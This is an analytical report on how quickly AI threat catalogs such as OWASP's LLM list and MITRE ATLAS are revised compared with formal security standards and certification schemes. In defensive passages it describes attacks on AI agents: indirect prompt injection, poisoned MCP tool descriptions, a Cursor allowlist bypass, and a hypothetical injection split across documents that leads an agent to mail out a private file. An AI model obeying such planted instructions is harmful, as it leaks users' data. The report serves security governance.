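Spies bribed employees and stole passwords long before anyone trained a language model, and RAND's lists of threats to model weights seem to have changed little. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 38 of their 44 attack vectors as inherited from the 2024 report and six as new. The new ones are surveillance from outside, surveillance from inside, looking over someone's shoulder, drawing out information in conversation, risks from former employees, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks insights.

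This is weaker evidence than it looks. Much of the continuity comes from the method, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out to extend the 2024 framework and kept its nine categories. The inherited entries have also changed in ways that a comparison of totals would miss. Password cracking and model distillation were separate vectors in 2024, but neither has an entry under that name in the new overview. Leakage through AI coding assistants has one, in the AI-specific category. The editors may have merged or renamed some entries, which would be ordinary maintenance.

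The threats also change at different speeds. In its 2024 scores, RAND marked the AI-specific vectors as likely to change very quickly, but not wiretaps or break-ins. In the newer assessment, experts thought that even amateurs could exploit misconfigured systems, exposed passwords and the risks from former employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this mainly to the defender's human and procedural failures. A company that leaves its passwords in public code is already exposed, so a new attack technique would make little difference to that risk.

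An attack can also stay the same while the people able to carry it out change. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a zero-day, a software flaw that its vendor does not yet know about. Under the budgets RAND assigns to attackers, an opportunistic professional with $10,000 can barely afford the cheapest flaw, and a criminal syndicate with $1 million cannot afford the most expensive. If automated tools cut these prices by 90%, the syndicate could afford any of them, and even an amateur with $1,000 could afford the cheapest. The attack vector would keep its name, but under RAND's scoring rule some defenses might have to move to a lower level.

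RAND describes attackers by their expertise, numbers, time and money. If software can supply expertise or labor, those descriptions become a poorer guide to what a given attacker can do. AI makes this problem more than hypothetical. Anthropic's 2026 study of 832 banned accounts found only a weak link between an actor's skill and the number of techniques the actor used. In November 2026, Google and CISA, the U.S. cybersecurity agency, published reports on automated attack tools.

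An amateur who uses such tools could fit the classes in two ways. RAND describes each class as operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" those of a certain group, so an amateur whose tools do the work of ten experienced professionals belongs with the syndicates in OC3, the third class. The measures at SL1 could then stay the same, but companies that used to face only amateurs might now need SL3. Alternatively, the amateur could stay in OC1 because they are still one person with $1,000. SL1 would then need much stronger measures to keep stopping amateurs.

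The first reading fits RAND's wording better and keeps the definitions stable, but someone still has to update the examples of who belongs in each class and reassess which class a company should expect to face. A company that chose SL2 in 2024 because syndicates seemed unlikely to target it should check whether that is still true, even if RAND never revises SL2.

Skill may still matter despite the weak link Anthropic found in its study. Someone can try many techniques and fail at all of them, while an expert may need only two. The sample of banned accounts also leaves out everyone Anthropic did not catch, and careful attackers may be harder to catch. The existence of automated tools does not show that an amateur could steal weights from a company with SL3 defenses. To learn that, testers would have to give amateurs the tools and measure how far they got against such a company.

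AI tools will also probably help the lower classes of attackers more than the higher ones. An AI tool can help an amateur find a flaw or write convincing messages, but it cannot provide a state's access to telephone networks, built up over decades, or its legal protection for spies. This difference matters for which levels are revised first. The SL5 standard develops the level for the strongest attackers, while the benchmarks for SL1 to SL3, where AI tools could change the most, still date from 2024.

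## How much faster the catalogs change, measured

OWASP has published a new edition of its LLM list about every 18 months, while NIST left almost 18 years between the last two editions of FIPS 140. Going by those dates, the catalog changes about twelve times as fast as the standard. A fair comparison needs more than one measure, though, because a new edition may repeat most of the previous one, and an existing document may already cover a new attack.

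### Four measures and a counting rule

| Measure | Formula | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Revision interval | Date of the new edition − date of the previous one | How much changed, and when users switched |
| Latency | Date a document first names an attack − date of its first public demonstration | Cases where a broader entry already covered the attack |
| Entry churn | 1 − (entries in both editions ÷ all distinct entries) | Changes inside an entry, and threats missing from both editions |
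| Control churn | 1 − (controls in both editions ÷ all distinct controls) | Whether the controls still work |

Both churn measures run from 0, when two editions have the same items, to 1, when they have none in common. Neither rises in proportion to the number of items replaced. If editors replace one entry in a list of ten, the two editions have eleven distinct entries and share nine, so churn is 1 − 9/11, or 18 percent. If they replace two, churn is 1 − 8/12, or 33 percent.

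Churn also depends on when two items count as the same. Renamed and widened entries count as the same as their predecessors, as in Respan's table of the three LLM editions. Two controls count as the same if a team that followed the older one would already have done the main part of the newer one. Where another reader could reasonably count differently, the figures below are ranges.

A control can also stay in a catalog after attackers have found a way around it. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes such a case in Cursor, a coding agent with an allowlist of commands it may run without asking. An attacker who tampered with the agent's working environment could make harmless-looking allowlisted commands run malicious code. The allowlist made the attack easier because it approved those commands automatically. A catalog that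 recommended allowlists before and after this discovery would have zero control churn, even though developers had to rebuild theirs.

### Revision intervals

The intervals below are in months. An interval is open if its document had no successor by November 2026, and open intervals can only get longer.

| Document | From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threat catalogs and guides** | | | |
| ATLAS updates | June 2021 | October 2025 | 3.1 on average |
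| ATT&CK major versions | October 2020 | October 2026 | 6 |
| OWASP's report on agent security and governance | 2025 | 2026 | About 12 |
| LLM Top 10, first to second edition | August 2023 | November 2024 | 15.6 |
| LLM Top 10, second to third edition | November 2024 | August 2026 | 20.5 |
| Agentic Top 10 | December 2025 | None yet | 11, open |
| **Standards and security levels** | | | |
| ETSI, specification to European standard | April 2025 | December 2025 | 8 |
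| SP 800-53, release 5.1.1 to 5.2.0 | November 2023 | August 2025 | 21 |
| CMMC, version 1.0 to 2.0 | January 2020 | November 2021 | 22 |
| RAND's weight-security levels | May 2024 | None yet | 30, open |
| SP 800-171, Revision 2 to 3 | February 2020 | May 2024 | 51 |
| SP 800-53, Revision 4 to 5 | 2013 | 2020 | About 84 |
| IEC 62443-3-3 | 2013 | None yet | Over 120, open |
| Common Criteria, ISO editions | 2009 | 2022 | About 156 |
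| FIPS 140-2 to 140-3 | May 2001 | March 2019 | 214 |

The contrast with FIPS 140 and the Common Criteria is as large as people usually assume, but it is much smaller with SP 800-171, whose interval was about three times the LLM list's average. Three intervals in the lower half of the table are about as short as OWASP's, or shorter. CMMC went from version 1.0 to 2.0 in 22 months, NIST's two minor releases of SP 800-53 came 21 months apart, and ETSI turned its specification into a European standard in eight months.

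There are reasons to discount all three. The 2021 date for CMMC is only when it was announced, and the program took three more years to come into force. The minor releases of SP 800-53 changed few controls, and ETSI started from a text that others had largely settled. Still, standards bodies can evidently publish a change within two years when it is small or the main arguments are over.

ATLAS is harder to compare with OWASP. The 17 intervals between MITRE's updates up to October 2025 have a median of three months and a maximum of seven. But an update isn't equivalent to an OWASP edition, because it normally adds to the catalog without replacing it, and some of the recorded changes are to the ATLAS website. A major version of the data may be a closer match. MITRE went from version 2.0.0 in June 2021 to 5.0.0 in September 2025, which is three major versions in 51 months, or one every 17, almost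 exactly OWASP's pace. However, the major number may depend more on the file format than on the threats, since version 5.0.0 introduced the maturity labels.

OWASP's revisions have also slowed, while MITRE's have sped up. OWASP's second interval was about a third longer than its first. MITRE published in August, September and October 2025 and has since announced monthly releases.

A revision interval ends when the new edition is published, which may be long before anyone has to use it. NIST replaced Revision 2 of SP 800-171 after 51 months, but defense contractors were still following Revision 2 in November 2026, when it was 81 months old. The formal standards are further behind the catalogs than the table suggests if we measure by the age of the text in use.

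### Latency for two attacks

An attack that becomes public today can be listed in the next edition at the earliest. The average wait for that edition is longer than half the average interval, because more attacks turn up during long intervals than during short ones. If attacks appear at a steady rate, the average wait equals the sum of the squared intervals divided by twice the sum of the intervals. That is 2.1 months for the ATLAS updates up to October 2025, about nine months for the LLM list, and seven and a half years for FIPS 140, which had intervals of about 7 and 18 years.

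These are minimum figures, because editors also need time to assess an attack, and a committee may miss its first chance to include it. A standard may also name an attack long before requiring tests for it. NIST named power-measurement attacks in FIPS 140-2 in 2001, two years after researchers published a highly effective one, but added tests for them only in the 2019 edition.

For AI, two attacks allow a comparison across all three kinds of document. The first is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions in material the model will read later, such as a web page, without having to type anything into the application. The second involves the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools. Each tool has a plain-language description that the model reads to decide when and how to use the tool, and an attacker who controls the description can hide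 instructions in it.

| | Indirect prompt injection | Poisoned tool descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| First described | February 2023 | 2025 |
| OWASP | 5 to 6 months (LLM list, August 2023) | Under 12 months (agentic list, December 2025) |
| ATLAS | About 30 months at most (by August 2025) | Under 14 months (close match, February 2026) |
| Formal standard | About 34 months at most (ETSI, December 2025) | No confirmed date |

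The starting date for indirect injection is the publication date of *Not What You've Signed Up For*, a paper OWASP cites in version 1.1 of its list. A July 1, 2023 draft of the list (OWASP, 2023) already included the example of a malicious prompt in a web page, and the first edition a month later used the word "indirect". OWASP was partly lucky with the timing. It approved the project about three months after the paper came out, so the attack was among the first things the volunteers had to write about. If the paper had appeared in November 2023, just after version 1.1, the next edition would have been a year away.

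For ATLAS, only an upper limit on the latency is certain. When MITRE added a "triggered" variant of prompt injection in September 2025, ATLAS already had direct and indirect variants. Any of the eight updates MITRE published between March 2023 and that release could have introduced the indirect variant, so the latency could be as short as two months.

The ETSI figure is also an upper limit, because the draft of ISO/IEC 27090 that went out for British comment in April 2025 may have named indirect injection first, which would cut the latency to 26 months. But ETSI's standard mentions the attack only in its introduction. If latency ran until a numbered requirement named the attack, the figure for ETSI's standard would still be increasing.

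The dates for poisoned tool descriptions are less precise, because the starting point is a year rather than a month and the matches are less exact. OWASP's agentic list has a matching category, ASI04, for tools that bring in malicious behavior at run time. None of the techniques MITRE added in September 2025 has a name that fits. One of them, "Discover AI Agent Configuration: Tool Definitions", covers an attacker finding out what tools an agent has, not tampering with their descriptions. By February 2026 MITRE had a technique for compromising an agent's software supply chain, which it applied to an add-on containing a hidden prompt.

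Real cases don't always fit the names either. Help Net Security reports that postmark-mcp, the first malicious MCP server found in the wild, had fifteen clean versions before its maker added one line of code that sent data out. Like a poisoned tool description, the attack depended on trust in a tool, but the malicious part was in the program itself.

Latency also depends on whether a catalog has to name an attack or only cover it. In August 2023, OWASP described indirect injections as ones that "manipulate inputs from external sources". A tool description from somebody else's server is such an input, so the entry covered the MCP attack at least 17 months before anyone described it, which makes the latency negative. The right measure depends on the reader. People who write detection rules need the specific name to know where to look, while developers who limit what an agent can do after reading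 untrusted text need only the broad entry.

### Entry churn and renumbering

The 2026 edition of the LLM list changed very little by entry churn, although most of its numbers changed.

| Revision of the LLM list | Renamed entries count as the same | Renamed entries count as new |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | 33 percent (8 shared of 12) | 82 percent (3 shared of 17) |
| 2025 to 2026 | 0 percent (10 shared of 10) | 18 percent (9 shared of 11) |

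The only renamed entry in 2026 was System Prompt Leakage, now Hidden Context Exposure. The new entry includes everything in the old one, so zero is the better figure for that revision. For the earlier revision, the strict count is too high because it includes the change from "Supply Chain Vulnerabilities" to "Supply Chain" as one threat removed and another added. The 33 percent comes from real changes to the list, in which two new entries replaced two old ones.

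In each of the two revisions, eight of the ten codes came to refer to a different entry. This affects documents that cite the codes, such as a list of controls on RAND's website. The list links two measures, watching for unusual traffic and for unusual inputs or outputs, to "LLM04: Model Denial of Service", which was correct in 2023. LLM04 has since meant Data and Model Poisoning and then Supply Chain. Readers can still work out which entry RAND meant because the list also gives its name, and the measures are no less useful than before.

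OWASP added new material even though entry churn was zero. Citadelo (2026), a company that tests the security of AI applications, notes that the document grew from 46 pages to 122. According to Respan, OWASP put four newer risks, including insecure code written by AI assistants, into existing entries because thin new categories would have fragmented the list.

If OWASP had instead given each its own entry in a list of fourteen, churn would have been 29 percent with the same threats in the document. The limit of ten also means that an entry can join or leave the list when nothing outside the list has changed. In 2023, OWASP's volunteers wrote up 43 threats and voted to keep ten.

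MITRE has no such limit, so most churn in ATLAS is growth. When a catalog grows, its churn is at least the increase divided by the new total. ATLAS grew from 112 techniques and sub-techniques in September 2025 to about 170 in May 2026, so its churn was at least 34 percent in eight months. The same calculation for ATT&CK gives at least 1.3 percent between its April and October 2026 versions. Since MITRE maintains both, much of ATLAS's speed seems to come from being a young catalog of a young field, and it may slow down as the obvious gaps are filled.

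RAND's lists of attack vectors had churn of about 14 percent between the 2024 report on weights and the 2026 report on algorithmic insights, if all 38 older vectors carried over. That is within the range for the latest revision of the LLM list. But some of the six additions, such as looking over somebody's shoulder, are hardly new attacks. RAND added them because it was protecting a different asset. Entry churn doesn't show whether an added attack is new or the editors have just become interested in it.

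The four measures also don't capture what a catalog leaves out. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) tries to measure this directly by scoring 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to systems of several cooperating agents. OWASP's agentic work scored highest, with 65.3 percent coverage. The frameworks scored lowest on data leakage and on non-determinism, an agent's tendency to behave differently on each run.

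The ranking is somewhat uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues had a generative AI model propose about 1,700 candidate threats, and one certified specialist did the initial review. They also told the model to look for threats that differed from those in NIST's publications, which put NIST's frameworks at a disadvantage. The study is better evidence that even the most up-to-date catalogs have gaps than of how large those gaps are.

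### Control churn

For prompt injection, OWASP recommended five controls in October 2023 and OWASP recommended seven in the 2025 edition.

| October 2023 | 2025 edition | Same control? |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model only the access it needs | Give the model only the access it needs | Yes |
| Ask the user before privileged operations | Require human approval for high-risk actions | Yes |
| Separate external content from the user's prompt | Separate and label external content | Yes |
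| Set trust boundaries and treat the model as an untrusted user | Run attack simulations that treat the model as an untrusted user | Debatable |
| Check inputs and outputs by hand from time to time | Filter inputs and outputs | Debatable |
| None | Restrict the model's behavior through its instructions | New |
| None | Define output formats and check them with ordinary code | New |

If the two debatable pairs count as different, the editions share three of nine distinct controls and churn is 67 percent. If they count as the same, the editions share five of seven and churn is 29 percent. One of the debatable cases is the return of an earlier control, input validation, which the July 2023 draft recommended and version 1.1 omitted.

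Output handling concerns what an application does with a model's answer before passing it to a browser, a database or another program. OWASP went from three controls to seven in this category. It kept the original three, which were to treat the model like any other user and check what it sends, to follow OWASP's general standard for verifying application security, and to encode output so that a browser won't run it as code. It added encoding suited to each destination, safer database queries, browser rules against injected scripts, and logging. Churn was 57 percent, all from additions. Most of the additions are ordinary web security measures, and a company that followed the general standard in 2023 probably had several of them already.

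So between the first two editions, the controls for these entries changed about as much as the list of entries did, and possibly more. But of the eight controls OWASP recommended for the two entries in 2023, six remained in 2025 on the strict count and all eight on the generous one, so a team that had followed the 2023 advice needed to add controls but reverse almost none of its earlier work.

For the 2026 edition, the evidence comes from vendors' summaries, which are too selective to support a percentage. They suggest that OWASP changed the priority of its prompt injection controls more than the controls themselves. Citadelo reports that filtering and prevention remain but come after limiting what a model can do after a successful injection. This reasoning dates back to at least October 2023, when OWASP wrote that there was "no fool-proof prevention within the LLM" and put restricted access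 first among its controls. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* was, if anything, less definite, calling it "unclear" whether foolproof prevention exists.

Excessive agency moved up the 2026 list, but Citadelo found that its mitigations had changed little. The three causes OWASP names (too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy) are the same as in 2023. In Citadelo's example, a tool that summarizes email needs to read messages but not send them. It should also run with the permissions of the person using it, so it can't act for anyone else. Respan describes a more specific control in the 2026 text: an ordinary program with fixed rules rechecks each privileged action just before it runs. A team that already limited its agents' permissions would have to add that check but could keep its existing limits.

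For output handling, Invicti lists two attack routes that OWASP added in 2026. In one, a command-line window executes control codes hidden in a model's answer. In the other, a program automatically fetches images or other files that the answer refers to, and the request can carry private data out. The original control, checking output before another program acts on it, applies to both, though a developer who had considered only web pages would have to add checks in new places.

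New advice was more common in entries where OWASP had rethought the risk. For misinformation, Citadelo reports two new measures for agents that act on a model's output. The first is to make sure that an answer rests on current, authoritative sources before anything acts on it. The second is to separate the step that generates a claim from the step that acts on it, with a check in between. This entry kept its name and counts as unchanged in the entry churn, so a team that read only the titles would miss the new measures.

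### The pace of agent software

The software these documents describe changes much faster than the documents do. For its latest report on agent security, OWASP tracked 53 agent projects, 28 of them coding agents. Help Net Security reports that seven of the 53 release updates at least daily. The fastest, cua, averaged one release every eight hours. At that rate, it would publish about 90 releases between monthly editions of ATLAS and nearly 1,900 between the second and third editions of OWASP's LLM list.

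Release counts overstate how fast the threats change. Most updates to any program fix bugs or add small features, and the other 46 projects release less than once a day. Security advisories, the public notices of flaws in a product, are a more direct measure. The five projects with the most advisories had 118 in total, including 57 for the workflow platform n8n and 22 for Claude Code. These counts are also imperfect, because a project that looks hard for flaws and reports them openly will have more advisories than a careless one.

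Some attacks end before anyone could revise a document. In March 2026, a backdoored version of LiteLLM was available for three hours on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. LiteLLM connects dozens of agent frameworks to language models, and people downloaded the package almost 47,000 times in that time. Revising a catalog monthly would have helped no more than revising it yearly. But supply-chain attacks had been on OWASP's LLM list since 2023, so a team that had acted on that entry would already have had some protection.

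Some controls also remain useful when the software changes every day. Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which Help Net Security describes, an agent that works without human approval may have no more than two of three properties: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. The rule stays the same for a developer who publishes three releases a day, but the developer has to check whether any release gives the agent the third property.

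## Ways to connect a slow standard to a fast-changing list

A standard can keep the same levels for ten years and still account for attacks published last month if the fast-changing material is in a separate document linked to the standard. Standards bodies and regulators link the two in at least five ways, which differ in who decides that a new attack counts, how soon an assessed organization has to respond, and what happens to older certificates.

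### Dated and undated references

The simplest way to connect the two is for the standard to cite the list. A dated reference, such as "ISO/IEC 15408-1:2022", names one edition, and later editions have no effect until somebody changes the citation. An undated reference names only the document, and the current edition applies. If a buyer requires suppliers to test their agents against the December 2025 edition of OWASP's agentic list, they can keep using that edition until the buyer changes the requirement. If the requirement gives no date, OWASP's volunteers can change every supplier's duties by publishing a second edition.

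U.S. agencies often give legal force to documents they did not write through incorporation by reference. Once the Office of the Federal Register approves, the cited material has the same legal status as if it were printed in full in the regulations. The agency must identify the material by date and edition. Title 1, section 51.1(f), of the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) limits the approval to that edition and excludes future revisions. *What is the proper language of incorporation*, in the online eCFR, was current to August 13, 2026, and shows no amendment to Title 1 since December 2022, so the rule still applied on that date.

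The restriction makes sense because the cited text has the force of law. If later editions took effect automatically, a private committee could change federal regulations without the public notice and comment that agencies must normally provide.

The drawback of a dated reference is that the cited text becomes outdated. An agency that wants to require the new edition has to change its regulation, and until then organizations only have to meet the old edition. This is why CMMC assessors still use a NIST document from 2020. By contrast, the clause that the Department of Defense had to suspend in 2024 worked like an undated reference.

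A regulator can ease the move to a new edition of a standard by accepting both editions for a while. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets the rules for the EUCC, the European Union's certification scheme based on the Common Criteria. It cites the 2022 edition of the standard by year but allows certificates under the previous edition until the end of 2027. This gives manufacturers time to adapt, but buyers have to check which edition a certificate refers to.

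### Supporting documents for smart cards

In Common Criteria evaluations of smart cards, a level sets how resistant a card must be to attack. Separate documents describe the attacks and how to score them, so experts can update the attack descriptions without rewriting the levels.

The relevant levels, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, set how thoroughly an evaluator looks for exploitable weaknesses and how capable an attacker the product must resist. At AVA_VAN.5, the product must resist attackers with "high" attack potential. The EUCC labels levels 1 and 2 "substantial" and levels 3 to 5 "high".

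ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes the supporting documents. One of them, *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), describes nine families of attack, including physically altering the chip, disturbing it with light or voltage, and working out keys from its power use. Evaluators must consider at least these examples, and ENISA encourages laboratories to look for new ones. CESTI LETI, a French evaluation laboratory, explains in its slides that smart cards have their own scoring table because research on attacking them moves extremely quickly and a powerful attack isn't necessarily costly.

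The evaluator scores two phases of an attack, identification and exploitation. Identification is developing the attack and showing that it succeeds. Exploitation is repeating it on another card, usually by following a script from the identification phase. In each phase, the attack gets more points if it needs more time, skill, inside knowledge, sample cards or equipment. Special test samples that aren't on sale can add points in the identification phase. The evaluator adds the points from both phases, and a higher total means a harder attack.

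The attack below is invented, but the points come from ENISA's table. The second pair of columns covers the same attack after somebody has published a tool that makes it faster and easier.

| Factor | Identification, before the tool | Exploitation, before the tool | Identification, after | Exploitation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over one month: 5 | Under one month: 6 | Under one month: 3 | Under one week: 4 |
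| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Expert: 4 | Proficient: 2 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the design | Sensitive: 4 | Public: 0 | Sensitive: 4 | Public: 0 |
| Sample cards | Under 30: 1 | Under 10: 0 | Under 30: 1 | Under 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialized: 3 | Specialized: 4 | Specialized: 3 | Specialized: 4 |
| Special test samples | Not required: 0 | Not applicable | Not required: 0 | Not applicable |
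| **Total** | **18** | **14** | **13** | **10** |

Before the tool came out, the attack scored 32. A score of 31 or more means the card resists attackers with high potential, so this attack didn't prevent it from reaching AVA_VAN.5. Now the attack scores 23, which is in the "enhanced-basic" range of 21 to 24. The card no longer meets AVA_VAN.5, although nobody has changed the card, the scoring table or the definition of the level.

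The scoring method also accounts for aging in other ways. The time and expertise spent inventing a new type of attack count only until a date the certification body sets. Equipment gets points mainly for its price, with thresholds at €10,000 and €200,000. If the price of a laser workstation falls from €250,000 to €150,000, the workstation moves from "bespoke" to "specialized", and every attack that depends on it loses four points over the two phases.

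#### How long an update takes

Changing the guidance itself takes longer. Version 2 of the smart card document went through these steps:

1. In February 2024, a European group of specialists published the underlying text, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024).
2. In February 2025, ENISA had a version for the EUCC. A group of national authorities endorsed it on March 11.
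3. On August 4, the Commission gave notice of the European Commission's *Draft Commission Implementing Regulation amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2025), which would make the new version binding. Comments closed on October 3.
4. On December 8, the Commission adopted the final text, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025). It took effect on December 29.

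The process took 22 months, although ENISA describes the changes as a clarification of some rules on access to information and a reference to a new document. The new version applies only to certifications and re-assessments that start on or after December 29, 2025. This keeps the rules from changing in the middle of an evaluation, but evaluators may have used different versions for two cards certified in the same month. The certification report must state which version the evaluator used, and ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024) keeps the old version in an archive.

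#### What the holder of a certificate must do

Under the European Commission's rules, a certificate holder that learns of a possible weakness must record it and analyze its effect on the product without waiting for new guidance. The analysis includes an attack-potential score where one applies. If the weakness probably affects the product's conformity, the holder must report it to the certification body and then propose a remedy, and the body reviews the certificate. If the weakness matters at the certified level and nobody can fix it, the body must withdraw the certificate.

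A certification body can also re-assess an unchanged product because the threats have changed. It may then confirm, extend or withdraw the certificate, or replace it with one of different scope. The card in the example might get a replacement certificate at AVA_VAN.3 if no easier attack existed. The card would still have the EU label "high", so a buyer who read only the label would not notice that it had dropped two levels.

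This procedure has several weak points. The holder makes the first analysis and has an interest in a reassuring score. The Commission sets no fixed deadline for that analysis, only a time "appropriate" to how serious and exploitable the weakness is. National authorities do their own checks but are required to cover only 4 percent of certificates a year. A certificate normally lasts up to five years, so an outdated one could remain in use for a long time if the holder misses or underrates a new attack.

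The method also depends on a narrow type of product and a community of laboratories that knows it well. The Commission lists only two technical domains for the top two AVA_VAN levels, smart cards and certain protected hardware devices. Products outside these domains need their own approved specification or an exception.

AI agents would be hard to score with the smart card table. A proficient attacker might develop a prompt injection in an afternoon on an ordinary computer, and anyone could then copy it in minutes. That attack would get four points for identification and two for exploitation, and the total of six is far below the 16 needed for even a "basic" rating. The table isn't meant for agents, but the example shows the problem a committee would face. If similar attacks worked on most agents, those agents would all get the same bottom rating, however much their owners had limited the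 possible damage.

### NIST's overlays for AI systems

An overlay adapts a slowly revised control catalog to a new kind of system. The draft SL5 standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, and NIST is developing a series of overlays for AI based on the same catalog.

NIST plans to combine the controls in SP 800-53 with its more recent AI guidance, including its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A threat catalog thus informs the choice of controls without becoming part of the slower document. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* lists five proposed use cases:

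- using and adapting generative AI, such as an assistant
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents together
- security controls for AI developers

Controls for a single agent have to limit what it can reach and do. With several agents, one agent's output becomes another's input, and an agent may pass on its authority along with a task. OWASP's agentic list has categories for both problems. SP 800-53 already requires least privilege, which means giving each user or process only the access it needs. An overlay for a single agent could require an agent that reads outside mail to get approval before sending files. An overlay for several agents could add that no agent may pass on more authority than the task requires.

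The overlays for agents are still at an early stage. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, NIST released the concept paper for comment on August 14, 2025, and an annotated outline for predictive AI on January 8, 2026. It asked for comments on the outline by February 13 to use in the first public draft. On October 20, 2026, its project page listed the two agent cases but no draft overlay for either.

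The most recent change on the page is that NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS, because an executive order of September 29, 2026, requires agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST left earlier documents unaltered, so a contractor may find both names in use.

NIST decides what goes into an overlay, and a federal agency or customer decides whether a supplier has to follow it. The supplier must work out which use case fits its system, put the controls in place and collect evidence for an assessor. If a product update lets a single agent delegate work to other agents, the supplier must repeat these steps for the multi-agent use case.

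An overlay can also become outdated when the documents it draws on change. A new release of SP 800-53 may change a control that the overlay adapts, and the taxonomy may add an attack that none of the selected controls addresses. NIST would have to check for both. Overlays also have no ascending grades unless somebody adds them. Two organizations may tailor the same overlay differently, so a customer needs to know the overlay's name, its version and any exceptions.

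### Tracks in the SLSA framework

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a graded framework for protecting software while people write, build and distribute it. It divides its levels into tracks, each covering a different part of the process. Under the Build track, a supplier documents how it made a software package:

| Level | Requirement, from SLSA's *Build* | Problem it addresses |
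|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | None | None |
| Build L1 | A record of how the supplier built the package | Mistakes and missing documentation |
| Build L2 | A signed record from a hosted build service | Tampering after the build |
| Build L3 | A hardened build service | Tampering during the build |

The SLSA project introduced tracks so that a supplier could get credit for progress in one area without waiting for another. Tracks also make revision easier because, according to SLSA, the project can add more "without invalidating previous levels".

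An early version of SLSA had a single scale from 1 to 4, which included requirements for source code. Version 1.0, in April 2023, removed those requirements and kept the Build track. They returned as a separate track in version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) announced in November 2025 as backwards compatible with version 1.1. A supplier at Build L3 therefore kept its level, even if it had done nothing about the new track.

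The tracks have separate levels but share one version number, so a certificate that lists only "SLSA 1.2" doesn't show the holder's level in either track. "SLSA 3" alone could mean either level 3 of the old single scale or Build L3. A supplier should give the track, the level and the version.

The SLSA community takes each version through several stages before release. While working on version 1.2, it reorganized the Source track's levels between release candidates, before suppliers had certificates that depended on the final text. A working draft already describes another track, for detecting tampering with the build environment.

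Tracks keep old grades stable, but nobody has to adopt a new track until a customer asks for it. A supplier might advertise its Build L3 level for years and never mention that its source code has no level. More tracks also make suppliers harder to compare. If one has Build L3 and Source L1 while another has Build L1 and Source L3, neither ranks higher overall, and the buyer has to decide which risks matter more.

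### A graded standard for applications alone

OWASP has a graded standard, the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), that is separate from its top-ten lists. It gives developers and testers requirements for checking web applications and services. Its three levels range from basic defenses to the strictest requirements, which are for applications where a failure would be especially serious.

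OWASP published version 4.0 of the ASVS in March 2019 and version 5.0 in May 2025, with minor releases in between. The 74-month gap between these major versions is about four times the average interval between editions of OWASP's LLM list. Volunteers write both the standard and the list, and neither needs a vote by national standards bodies, so ISO-style ballots can't be why the ASVS changes more slowly. A more likely reason is that testers need precise requirements and developers need time to build to them.

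The ASVS also gives each requirement a number that can change between editions. OWASP recommends including the version when citing a requirement, for example "v5.0.0-1.2.5", which avoids the confusion caused by citing codes from the LLM list without a version. OWASP doesn't certify applications, but a customer can require a level in a contract and have a testing company check that the application meets it.

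The AI counterpart to the ASVS is the Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS). OWASP volunteers were drafting version 1.0 in public during 2025. The draft used the same three levels as the ASVS and set requirements for areas such as training data, model supply chains, agents' memory and the actions agents may take. Ordinary web security stays in the ASVS, so an AI application may need assessment against both.

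OWASP's frequently revised lists can refer readers to these slower standards. The 2023 LLM list, for instance, recommended the ASVS for handling a model's output. OWASP can then add a new attack to the list without changing the testable requirement. But a new entry in the list doesn't add a requirement to the ASVS or AISVS. Someone has to write the requirement, assign it a level and publish it in a new version of the standard.

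A separate standard makes room for requirements on agents, but it doesn't make an agent's resistance to misleading instructions any easier to test.

### A new attack on day 0

Suppose a company has an agent that reads customers' documents and sends mail. The company passed an assessment six months before day 0, when researchers publish a new way to manipulate such agents. An attacker splits an instruction across several documents that each look harmless. The agent stores the pieces in its memory, combines them later and sends the attacker a private file.

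The delays below are estimated from earlier revisions and assume that nobody speeds up the process because of the attack. They also assume that agents have a scheme like the EUCC and a finished NIST overlay, but agents have neither yet.

| Connection | When the company must deal with the new attack | What its existing certificate means |
|---|---|---|
| Dated reference | After a new edition and a change in the regulation, perhaps 32 months | The company met the old edition |
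| Undated reference | When the cited list includes the attack, if the duty is a continuing one | Unclear unless the certificate gives the edition |
| Supporting documents | When the company learns of the attack and has to analyze it | The same required resistance, which the agent may no longer have |
| Overlay | After NIST revises the overlay and a customer or agency requires the new version | The company met the old overlay, as tailored for its system |
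| Tracks | After a new version includes the attack and a customer requires it | The same level in the same track and version |
| Application standard | After a new version includes the attack and a customer requires it | The company met that level of the old version |

The 32-month estimate adds the longest interval between editions of OWASP's LLM list, 20.5 months, to the almost one year that CMMC's federal rule took from proposal to effect. The wait would be that long if the attack appeared just after one edition was published and the regulator proposed adopting the next edition as soon as it came out. With an undated reference to the same list, the company could have to respond after 20.5 months. A reference to ATLAS could cut the wait to weeks if MITRE kept to monthly releases and accepted the attack quickly.

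An overlay might change fairly fast. NIST published its 2025 minor release of SP 800-53 about five weeks after opening comments, but it had already written the draft. New tracks can take much longer. SLSA had no source requirements for the 31 months between versions 1.0 and 1.2. A minor version of an application standard could come out at any time, but a requirement that had to wait for a major version could be delayed by up to six years, judging by the last gap between major versions of ASVS.

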